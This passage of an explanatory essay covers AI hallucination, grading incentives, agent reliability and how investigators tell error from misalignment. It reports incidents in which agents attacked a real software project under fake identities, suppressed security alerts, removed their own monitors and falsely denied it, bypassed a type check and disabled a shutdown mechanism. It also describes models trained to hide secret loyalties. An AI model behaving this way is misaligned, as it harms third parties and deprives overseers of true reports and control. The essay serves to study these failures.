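Models also make errors that don't come from missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model processes the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letter by letter, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word and correctly found one D, so a better model fixed this error. Reasoning alone would not have produced Kalai's birthday, because a model needs more data or a web search to find it.

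### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks an answer, but it can also make the model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and less so after reinforcement learning (training by reward).

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of models' confident falsehood to the tests used to evaluate them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. Students guess on such exams too, but they learn outside school that bluffing has consequences. Kalai and colleagues examined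 ten widely used tests, and nine graded answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for an abstention, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Their remedy is to tell the model what a mistake costs. The instructions would state a confidence target *t*, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. A right answer would still earn 1 point and an abstention 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, a guess has an expected score of

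p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The table shows what a model can expect from answering at different levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong grading (t = 0) | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
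| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Systems A and B both score 80 under right-or-wrong grading, and System A could reach 81 if it guessed on the 15 questions it doubted and got one right. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, System A would score 80 − (5 × 3) = 65 if it abstained on those 15 questions, and System B would score 80 − (20 × 3) = 20.

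Some national exams have penalized wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues add two proposals to this practice. The first is to state the confidence target openly. If the penalty is secret, no single model can be best for every purpose, because some purposes may call for more caution than others. If the target is stated, the best policy is always to answer when confidence exceeds the target and abstain otherwise. The second proposal is to build these targets into the main tests on which developers compete, such as SWE-bench, which grades fixes to real software. A separate hallucination test would have little influence beside dozens of others that reward guessing.

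Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading, but not that this grading makes models guess. They did not train models under different grading rules and compare them, so their account of post-training remains a plausible argument about incentives. The remedy also depends on a model having some idea of how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research that found signs of this in models' answers and internal activity, which suggests that models often have information about their own uncertainty that they do not report. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, since a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing.

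### The case that capability is enough

If models hallucinate mostly because they lack knowledge or reason poorly, developers may need no special remedy, because more capable models will make fewer errors. A good deal of evidence supports this view.

Newer models hallucinate less often than their predecessors. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) gives OpenAI's own hallucination rates as 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. These rates should be read with some caution because OpenAI changed them after publication, at one point listing 9.4% for Sol, before restoring the originals.

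Larger models also do better than smaller ones from the same developer. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test by researchers in Switzerland and Germany. It asks 950 questions on court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-ups. Without web search, the average hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for the very small GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Among Anthropic's models, it fell from 79.5% for Haiku to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. More reasoning did not always help, because models that reasoned for longer wrote longer answers with more claims that could be wrong.

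*Safetywashing* (2024), an earlier paper with the same first author as MASK, points to the same conclusion. It compared models' scores on safety tests with their general capability. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, rose closely with capability. The title refers to the danger that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. The result suggests that some of what people call truthfulness improves as models become more capable, without separate work on it.

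TruthfulQA tests whether a model knows that common misconceptions are false, so it is unsurprising that more capable models do well on it. HalluHard and OpenAI's figures combine knowledge with restraint, the tendency of a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Finding out whether restraint also improves with capability requires measuring the two separately.

### Knowledge and restraint on AA-Omniscience

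Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience test in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without web search, and the score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that all but three of the models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Larger models tended to answer more questions correctly, but they were not always more reliable. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, while the small Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate.

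That rate is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It therefore gives the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get right, and a rate of 70% does not mean that 70% of its answers are false. Two simple formulas give the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly:

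share wrong = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy) = accuracy − net score

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports results for a revised version of the benchmark from October 2026, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The other values in the table can be calculated from these.

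| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | about 59% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 22% | about 5% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of right and wrong answers | about 24% | about 7% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.1 leads by 68 to 59 when wrong answers carry no penalty. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. This comparison may be a little unfair to Fable 5.1, which might have abstained more often if its instructions had stated the penalty.

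The same separation appears between successive models from one developer. In September, on the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than its predecessor, Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but also had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). By the formula above, wrong answers rose from about 22% to about 24% of all questions, and the net score stayed level. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a similar change for Claude Opus 5, which at its release led the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's general ranking. The model answered more often when it was uncertain than Opus 4.8 did, and its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%.

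Google's models changed in the opposite direction. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally accurate in Artificial Analysis's results, at 56% and 55%, but The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a hallucination rate 38 points lower for the newer model. The share of all questions answered wrongly therefore fell from roughly 40% to a little over 20%. Since accuracy did not improve, Google must have changed something other than how much the model knew, although the scores are not enough to identify what.

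A model can also be both restrained and highly capable. xAI's Grok 4.20 set a record for not hallucinating while scoring 48 on the Intelligence Index, well behind the leaders' 57, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. But Gemini 4 Carbon later led both AA-Omniscience and the Intelligence Index, as Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports.

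A low hallucination rate is not impressive on its own. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined most of the questions. The rate can also rise when a model makes no more errors than before. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 10/50 = 20%, because the rate counts only the questions it didn't get right. If its successor learns 30 of the 40 missing answers and still gets the same 10 wrong, the rate becomes 10/20 = 50%. A rising hallucination rate in a more knowledgeable model is therefore weak evidence that it has got worse. The evidence is stronger for Fable 5.1, because the share of all questions it got wrong also rose, though only by about two points.

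Artificial Analysis has gone some way towards the reform that Kalai and colleagues wanted. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate, so a developer that wants to lead the ranking now loses points when its model bluffs. Other parts of the index still count only passes, including a test of science tasks with a weight of 15%.

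### Agents that succeed once and fail the next time

An agent that books flights or edits files can be unreliable in ways that a quiz does not reveal. For example, it may complete a task today and fail at the same task tomorrow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) set out to measure this unreliability separately from the average success rate. Their first results, released in February 2026, covered 14 models. The later conference version covers 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, the newest of which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

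The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 tasks, because other researchers had found mistakes in the rest. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries:

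- *Consistency* is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions.
- *Robustness* is whether it copes with small changes. The researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.
- *Predictability* is whether its confidence indicates when it will succeed. After each task the agent rated its own confidence.
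- *Safety*, in a narrow sense, is how rarely it breaks rules and how little harm results. Another language model judged this from the record of each run.

Consistency of outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that succeeds in all five attempts at a task scores 1 on it, and so does an agent that fails all five. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. The first always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the others, so it scores 1. The second succeeds in three out of five attempts at every task, so it scores 0.04. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but could not do the same with the second.

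Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could complete a task often failed when they tried it again. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's blog post on the February results, *New Paper*, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. These figures are doubtful because readers later found an error in how an earlier preprint calculated the measure. The conference version still finds low consistency in all the models.

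Most agents recovered well when a tool failed or a data format changed, but many did worse when only the wording of their instructions changed. Testing agents with reworded instructions comes close to testing modal safety by rewording a question. The newest models were somewhat less sensitive to wording. The measure of robustness to rewording may understate the problem, because it divides average accuracy on the reworded tasks by average accuracy on the originals. If rewording made an agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, it would still get a perfect score.

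Predictability bears most directly on epistemic reliability, and the study separates it into two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did especially well. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence, which would be 50% of the time by chance. In the February results, most models did no better than chance on one of the two sets of tasks. In the later version, discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent with good calibration and poor discrimination resembles a System B that states 80% confidence in every answer.

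On the fourth dimension, recent models broke rules much less often than older ones. Their most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or refund.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons why their pessimism could be mistaken. First, other researchers might reasonably choose different measures, although they fixed their own before running the experiments. Second, accuracy might become so high that nobody minds if the remaining failures are unpredictable. They think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for agents working alone on high-stakes tasks, and in February they did not expect agents based on language models to reach that level. An agent handling 1,000 such tasks a day would fail ten times a day at 99% accuracy, and about once in 100 days at 99.999%. Third, reliability may be improving fast enough even if accuracy is improving faster. A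 straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they doubt progress will be linear because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The study has other limits. Two sets of tasks are a narrow sample, 26 tasks are few, and each set used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. The study also reduced the models' usual randomness where possible, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the results suggest. Most importantly, it includes none of the leading models of autumn 2026, such as Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra. It is good evidence that capability can grow for two years without much gain in consistency, but it cannot establish how consistent today's best agents are.

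### Which parts of reliability follow capability

A model states a falsehood when it lacks the right answer and responds anyway. Greater capability mainly helps it get the right answer, not decline to respond when it lacks one. More capable models avoid errors of reasoning, such as miscounting letters, and have fewer gaps in knowledge, but they still need to consult a source for facts that appear rarely or never in their training data. Even with a source, some errors remain. The Decoder reports that on HalluHard's research questions, web search cut the share of references that Claude Opus 4.5 got wrong from 38.6% to 7%, and the share of cases where the content did not match the source from 83.9% to 29.5%.

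Whether a model answers when it doesn't know depends much more on how its developer trains and tests it than on how capable it is. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon knew about 59% of the answers. A model that kept guessing at Fable 5.1's rate would have to know about 93% to make as few errors. Developers could close that gap by increasing knowledge alone, but Google has shown that they can reduce errors sooner by having models guess less often.

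Calibration has improved along with capability, but greater capability may not be the cause. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration, though they cannot confirm this because the companies keep their methods secret. Discrimination and consistency are the clearest candidates for work separate from raising capability. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways and do not always use the same one. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

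Greater capability would be enough if it made a model always right, since such a model would also be perfectly consistent and could express complete confidence without misleading anyone. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but consider it irrelevant in practice, because people give better models harder tasks. Artificial Analysis likewise raised the difficulty when it removed the questions that models had mastered, and most scores fell. Errors disappear from any fixed set of questions as models improve, but people have the most reason to consult a model, and the least ability to check its answers, on the hardest tasks it can handle. There they still depend on it to respond "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

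## Telling error apart from loss of control

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to change some software and run the tests. The agent reports that the tests passed, but in fact several fail. This could have happened in at least three ways:

- *Ignorance*: the agent ran an outdated copy of the tests, saw no failures and reported what it had seen.
- *A habit of guessing*: the agent never ran the tests, and reported a pass because its training had rewarded reports of success.
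- *Concealment*: the agent saw the failures and hid them so that the programmer would not look any further.

The programmer reads the same sentence in each case, but the right response differs. The forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a similar case, in which an agent deletes the code that monitors it. If the agent was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it would find a way around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive protection.

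The post uses a simplified form of Shah and colleagues' distinction between misalignment and mistakes, which depends on whether the system knew it was going against the user's intent. Ignorance therefore counts as a mistake and concealment as misalignment. Guessing is harder to classify. An agent that reports on tests it never ran presumably has the information that it didn't run them, so Shah and colleagues would probably class its report as misalignment, even though the agent isn't trying to escape anyone's control.

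### What evidence separates the explanations

Investigators cannot identify the cause from the report alone, because all three explanations predict it. They have to look at what the agent did beforehand, and then change the situation to see whether the report changes.

| Evidence | Ignorance | Habit of guessing | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the agent's actions | It received a misleading result | It received no result | It received the failures |
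| Researchers show it the correct result | The report becomes true | The report usually becomes true | The report may stay false |
| It can choose how closely a reviewer checks its work | No preference | No preference | It prefers a less thorough check |

None of these signs is decisive. An agent that received the failures may have misread them, and a careful, deceptive agent might choose the thorough check to look innocent.

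*Model Incrimination*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a two-step method for investigating why a model acted as it did. Investigators read the model's written reasoning to collect possible explanations, then test each one by altering the environment. Because they have no known answer to check their conclusions against, the researchers look for several independent experiments that point to the same cause.

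One of the models they tested was Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The forum post describes how researchers asked it to add a type checker, which catches a common class of programming errors, to a software library and then commit a file. The library already contained many such errors, which blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, Kimi broke its instructions and got around the check without fixing all the errors.

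The researchers asked whether Kimi did this on purpose. When they reduced the number of errors, the rate of workarounds fell smoothly, as expected if the model was avoiding effort. When they described the situation in the third person, Kimi never recommended leaving the errors in place, so it had probably not misunderstood the task. The researchers then let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It chose the narrow review no more often after a workaround than after honest work. They concluded that the laziness was real, but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They could easily have been wrong, because Kimi might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to hide what it had done.

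The post also lists ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, although they had been instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but it stopped when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths. The ten cases were chosen to make a point, so they can't be used to estimate how often an alarming action has an innocent cause.

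Asking the model is not enough to tell error apart from loss of control. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess when asked. Probes of a model's internal activity may not be enough either. *Position* (2026), a paper on weak evidence in misalignment research, describes a stress test in which models state falsehoods without trying to fool anyone, for example because they were prompted to be sarcastic or to give only wrong answers. A probe that reacted as strongly to these statements as to lies would be detecting falsehood rather than intent to deceive.

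Studies have often lacked comparisons of this kind. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, criticised many studies of "scheming" (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI likened them to 1970s studies in which excited researchers read too much into chimpanzees' use of sign language.

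### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Investigating one incident takes a lot of work. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried a statistical approach that covers many errors at once. They gave a model the same task many times and measured whether it failed the same way each time. They reasoned that a system pursuing a wrong goal should keep producing the same unwanted result, while a "hot mess" should produce a different one each time. The research came from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

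They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how far the individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

It runs from 0, when the model always fails in the same way, to 1, when its failures have no common direction. Suppose four systems each answer a question four times, and the correct answer is 100.

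| System | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| D | 98, 114, 98, 114 | 36 | 64 | 100 | 64% |
| E | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| F | 99, 103, 99, 103 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

Error-incoherence describes the composition of a system's errors, not their size. Systems C, D and E have the same average squared error but err in different ways. System F is far more accurate than System D but also more incoherent, because its bias has fallen further than its variance.

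Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities. For SWE-bench, they recorded which software tests each attempt passed and compared the result with a perfect score. They also used multiple-choice questions about safety, such as whether a model wants to avoid being switched off.

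Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding is that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have caused this pattern. To check, they split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but errors in the longer half were substantially more incoherent.

The results for larger models were mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their errors were more coherent on easy questions but about as incoherent, or slightly more so, on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser, which moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster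 than variance, which suggests that the models learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

Averaging several answers also reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. If System D averaged four independent answers each time, its variance would fall from 64 to 16 and its error from 100 to 52. Variance would then make up 31% of the error. But an agent cannot average an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

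Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal that nobody trained for. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They worry more about goals that developers train for by mistake. They divide bias into two parts: the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. Greater capability may close the first gap, but it does not narrow the second. Models' habit of guessing belongs to the second gap if, as Kalai and colleagues argue, developers' grading rewards it.

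### Disputes over the bias-variance study

The study drew heavy criticism in online forums for AI safety researchers. One complaint was that its technical sense of "incoherence" has little to do with the everyday one. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by the study's formula. A superhuman system that almost never failed could be highly incoherent if its few errors were random, and it could still overpower people. The team accepted that the word had caused confusion, since "coherence" can also mean making few errors or staying consistent within a single piece of work, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence".

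Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, defended the measure, though he agreed that it counts the broken model as coherent. He thought people would be much better off if a powerful system's remaining errors were mostly variance, because any unintended goal would then differ between copies of the system and change over time. He made an exception for systems that developers had directly trained towards a harmful goal. Whether inconsistency would stop a system from taking control is a separate question.

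Another objection is that a small model's bias, or consistent error, may come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein said he did not follow this distinction as the critic had worded it, but it matters a great deal for separating error from loss of control. A model that always names Hamburg as the capital of Germany has high bias but is not pursuing a goal. High variance is some evidence that a model is not steadily pursuing a wrong goal, but high bias is only weak evidence that it is, because ignorance or a trained habit can also produce high bias.

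The measure could also miss a schemer. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a deceptive schemer falls under bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome that people do not want. This is true if researchers measure the model while it is acting on its hidden goal. If it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the measurements will contain only its ordinary mistakes, which may be as scattered as any other model's.

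Critics also questioned what the experiments show. One argued that the original summary was misleading because coherence had stayed level or risen with model size in most of them. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this depends on how one weighs the experiments. He claimed only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, and he treated the effect of task length as the stronger result. Another critic suggested that even this effect might come from the questions instead of the models, because a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. If so, the correlation would still hold, but it would be harder to predict what would happen on other kinds of task.

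The hardest step is extending these findings to much more powerful models. The team ran its experiments in summer 2025, on models that developers have since far surpassed. Sohl-Dickstein trusts measured trends more than thought experiments, and points out that other trends in AI have held from toy systems up to capable models. One commenter defended the study's relevance by noting that many who fear loss of control expect a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good intentions do. Such a system would pursue its goals competently, so its failures should be consistent. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against this fear, though the commenter did not claim to know how strong. The evidence seems weak, given the age of the models and the narrow tasks.

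### Epistemic drift

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts that models' outputs vary more on harder tasks but thinks the study leaves out a third way to fail, which Kinne calls *epistemic drift*. A drifting model gives consistent answers and passes the standard checks, but its outputs move gradually away from reality in one direction. Its errors are neither random nor the result of pursuing a wrong goal. Organisations often validate a system once and then assume it stays reliable, although any update or further training may have changed it.

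In Hägele and colleagues' formula, however, epistemic drift is a form of bias. The formula compares a model's average answer with a correct one, so a model that consistently errs in one direction has high bias, whether or not its goals cause the errors. Kinne's criticism applies better to their interpretation of bias as resembling misalignment than to the measure itself.

Kinne does add change over time, which a single measurement leaves out. Suppose a hospital's test set lists 100 as the right answer, which was correct when staff compiled it. New evidence then changes the right answer to 110. A model that still answers 100 has a measured bias of zero, but its bias² against the new answer is 100. The test and the model are both out of date, just as an old model may still name a chief executive who has resigned. An update can also change the model while the world stays the same. An up-to-date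 test would catch both problems, but many open-ended tasks have no agreed answers to test against. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure bias only where the target is well defined.

Kinne does not measure epistemic drift in any system, and writes that standard evaluation practice lacks the tools to detect it rigorously. The closest the article comes to evidence is a 2025 study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. It found that 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation, and that devices without clinical trials were overrepresented among those recalled. This supports Kinne's point that regulators can ask the wrong question before approval, but it is poor evidence of drift because a device that fails in its first year may have been wrong from the start. To demonstrate drift, researchers would have to compare one system's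 outputs with fresh, independently checked outcomes at several dates and find that its error grew while the results of routine checks stayed normal.

### An attack on a real project during a test

In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing attacked real targets on the internet while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

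Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, had not told them to avoid using it, and had switched off some safeguards. AISI did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it had believed it was in a fictional scenario. On that evidence, the attack could have been a factual error, since cybersecurity tests normally use simulated targets and the agent may have mistaken a real person for part of the simulation.

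Four earlier incidents at Anthropic fit this explanation better, because the models had false information about where they were. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

In October, AISI tested whether ignorance explained the attack. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. If ignorance had caused the attack, this should have reduced the attack rate, but it did not. When asked, Mythos 5 often agreed that an attack would do harm, but it attacked when researchers let it continue instead.

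Mythos 5 justified its actions by wrongly concluding that the targets were simulated. AISI describes this as motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards the conclusion that lets the model carry on with its task. The model never made the opposite error of concluding that a simulated target was real, whereas honest confusion would more likely produce some errors of both kinds. But this one-sidedness does not prove motivated reasoning, because a model that had learned to expect simulated targets in tests would also err mostly in that direction. Such a model might even have read the statement that the target was real as part of the fiction.

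The replays make it unlikely that ignorance of the target alone explains the attack, but they do not establish that Mythos 5 had a hidden goal. It was pursuing the goal AISI had given it, which was to solve the challenge. A trained habit of finishing the task by almost any means would explain the attack and the convenient reasoning, even if the model had no plan to escape human control. In earlier cybersecurity tests, AISI found that every model cheated some of the time, with no clear trend as capability rose, and inferred that training methods substantially shape such behaviour. AISI also cautions that no one can tell from written reasoning alone exactly what drove Mythos 5, and that its analysis covers only cybersecurity tests.

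The incident also exposes a weakness in error-incoherence as a guide to danger. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic replayed the attack from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Suppose the correct behaviour is never to attack, and an attack counts as 1 and restraint as 0. If a model attacks with probability *p*, then

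- bias² = p²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- error = p² + p(1 − p) = p
- error-incoherence = p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p

Mythos 5's error-incoherence in the replays is therefore 17%, which looks like systematic misconduct. A model that attacked in 13% of replays would score 87%, which looks like an accident. In the original test, agents acted without permission in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), which gives a score of 92% if the different models are treated as one system. This calculation counts any rare action as incoherent, even if the agent deliberately chose when to act. Researchers need to change the circumstances to help establish why an agent does something harmful, because repeating the same task can only establish how often it does so.

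### An agent that denied removing its monitor

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had weakened the system that monitors them. In the first, an agent had an instruction not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history. It applied the instruction to automatic security alerts too and suppressed them. In the second, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's monitoring so that the result would match an existing example. When a user asked the agent directly whether it had removed the monitor, it replied that it "did not remove an enabled monitor", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*.

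This case is a more serious version of the false test report. The agent may not have known its answer was false, either because it had lost track of what it had done earlier or because it thought the monitor was not switched on. The word "enabled" in its reply would fit a belief that the monitor was off, but it would also fit an evasive answer. The agent may also have had a habit of reassuring users that nothing had gone wrong, or it may have known that it had removed a working monitor and lied about it.

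The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes OpenAI's finding that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and had then "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them". This is evidence against simple carelessness, since the agents had evidently recognized that monitoring could be affected. But an agent can think about an instruction and still sincerely misread it, and the finding does not show what information the second agent was using when it later answered the user.

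OpenAI has not chosen between the explanations. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), it suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but it is also testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that the company had seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. These cases make a one-off slip less likely, but either a habit or a wish to avoid oversight could explain them.

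Investigators could learn more by having the agent remove an unimportant component, such as a tool that formats text, in the same circumstances and asking it the same question. If it denied both removals equally often, its reports about its own work would be generally unreliable. If it admitted removing the formatting tool but denied removing the monitor, concealment would become much more plausible. They could also place the record of the removal directly before the question, which should correct an agent that had lost track of what it did.

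OpenAI responded without waiting for an explanation. Gulf News' *OpenAI reveals how its own AI agents bypassed safety monitoring* reports that the company changed its automated code review to detect and block attempts to switch off monitoring, and plans to stop tasks automatically when they do not meet its safety conditions. The cause still matters because these measures should work against a confused agent but may not be enough against one that is trying to avoid oversight.

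### Why control depends on true reports

Even if error and loss of control have different causes, each can make the other worse. People control an AI system by finding out what it is doing and then correcting or stopping it. They usually cannot watch every action, so they depend on the system's own reports, monitors' reports about it, and tests of its behavior. A false report or test result can allow a harmful action to continue, whether or not the falsehood is deliberate.

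The Indian Express reports that, by Anthropic's own account, one of its AI monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. Whether that reasoning was an honest error or a lie would have made no difference to the monitor. If the agent in OpenAI's first case really did misread its instructions, its error reduced control more directly, because the security team stopped receiving alerts.

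Reliability also depends on control, because a system that is trying to avoid control has a reason to give false reports. Its statements may become least reliable when people most need them. Improving epistemic reliability therefore helps with control mainly if it makes the system more honest as well as more accurate, since an agent that still conceals its actions can use greater accuracy to judge what to conceal.

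### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, has proposed making truth-seeking the basis of protection against loss of control. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and other researchers describe a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would not train the system to please users or bring about any outcome, so it would ideally have no goals of its own. It could help scientists with research and serve as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions.

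The guardrail would estimate the probability of harm across all the theories that fit the data, giving more weight to the likelier ones:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

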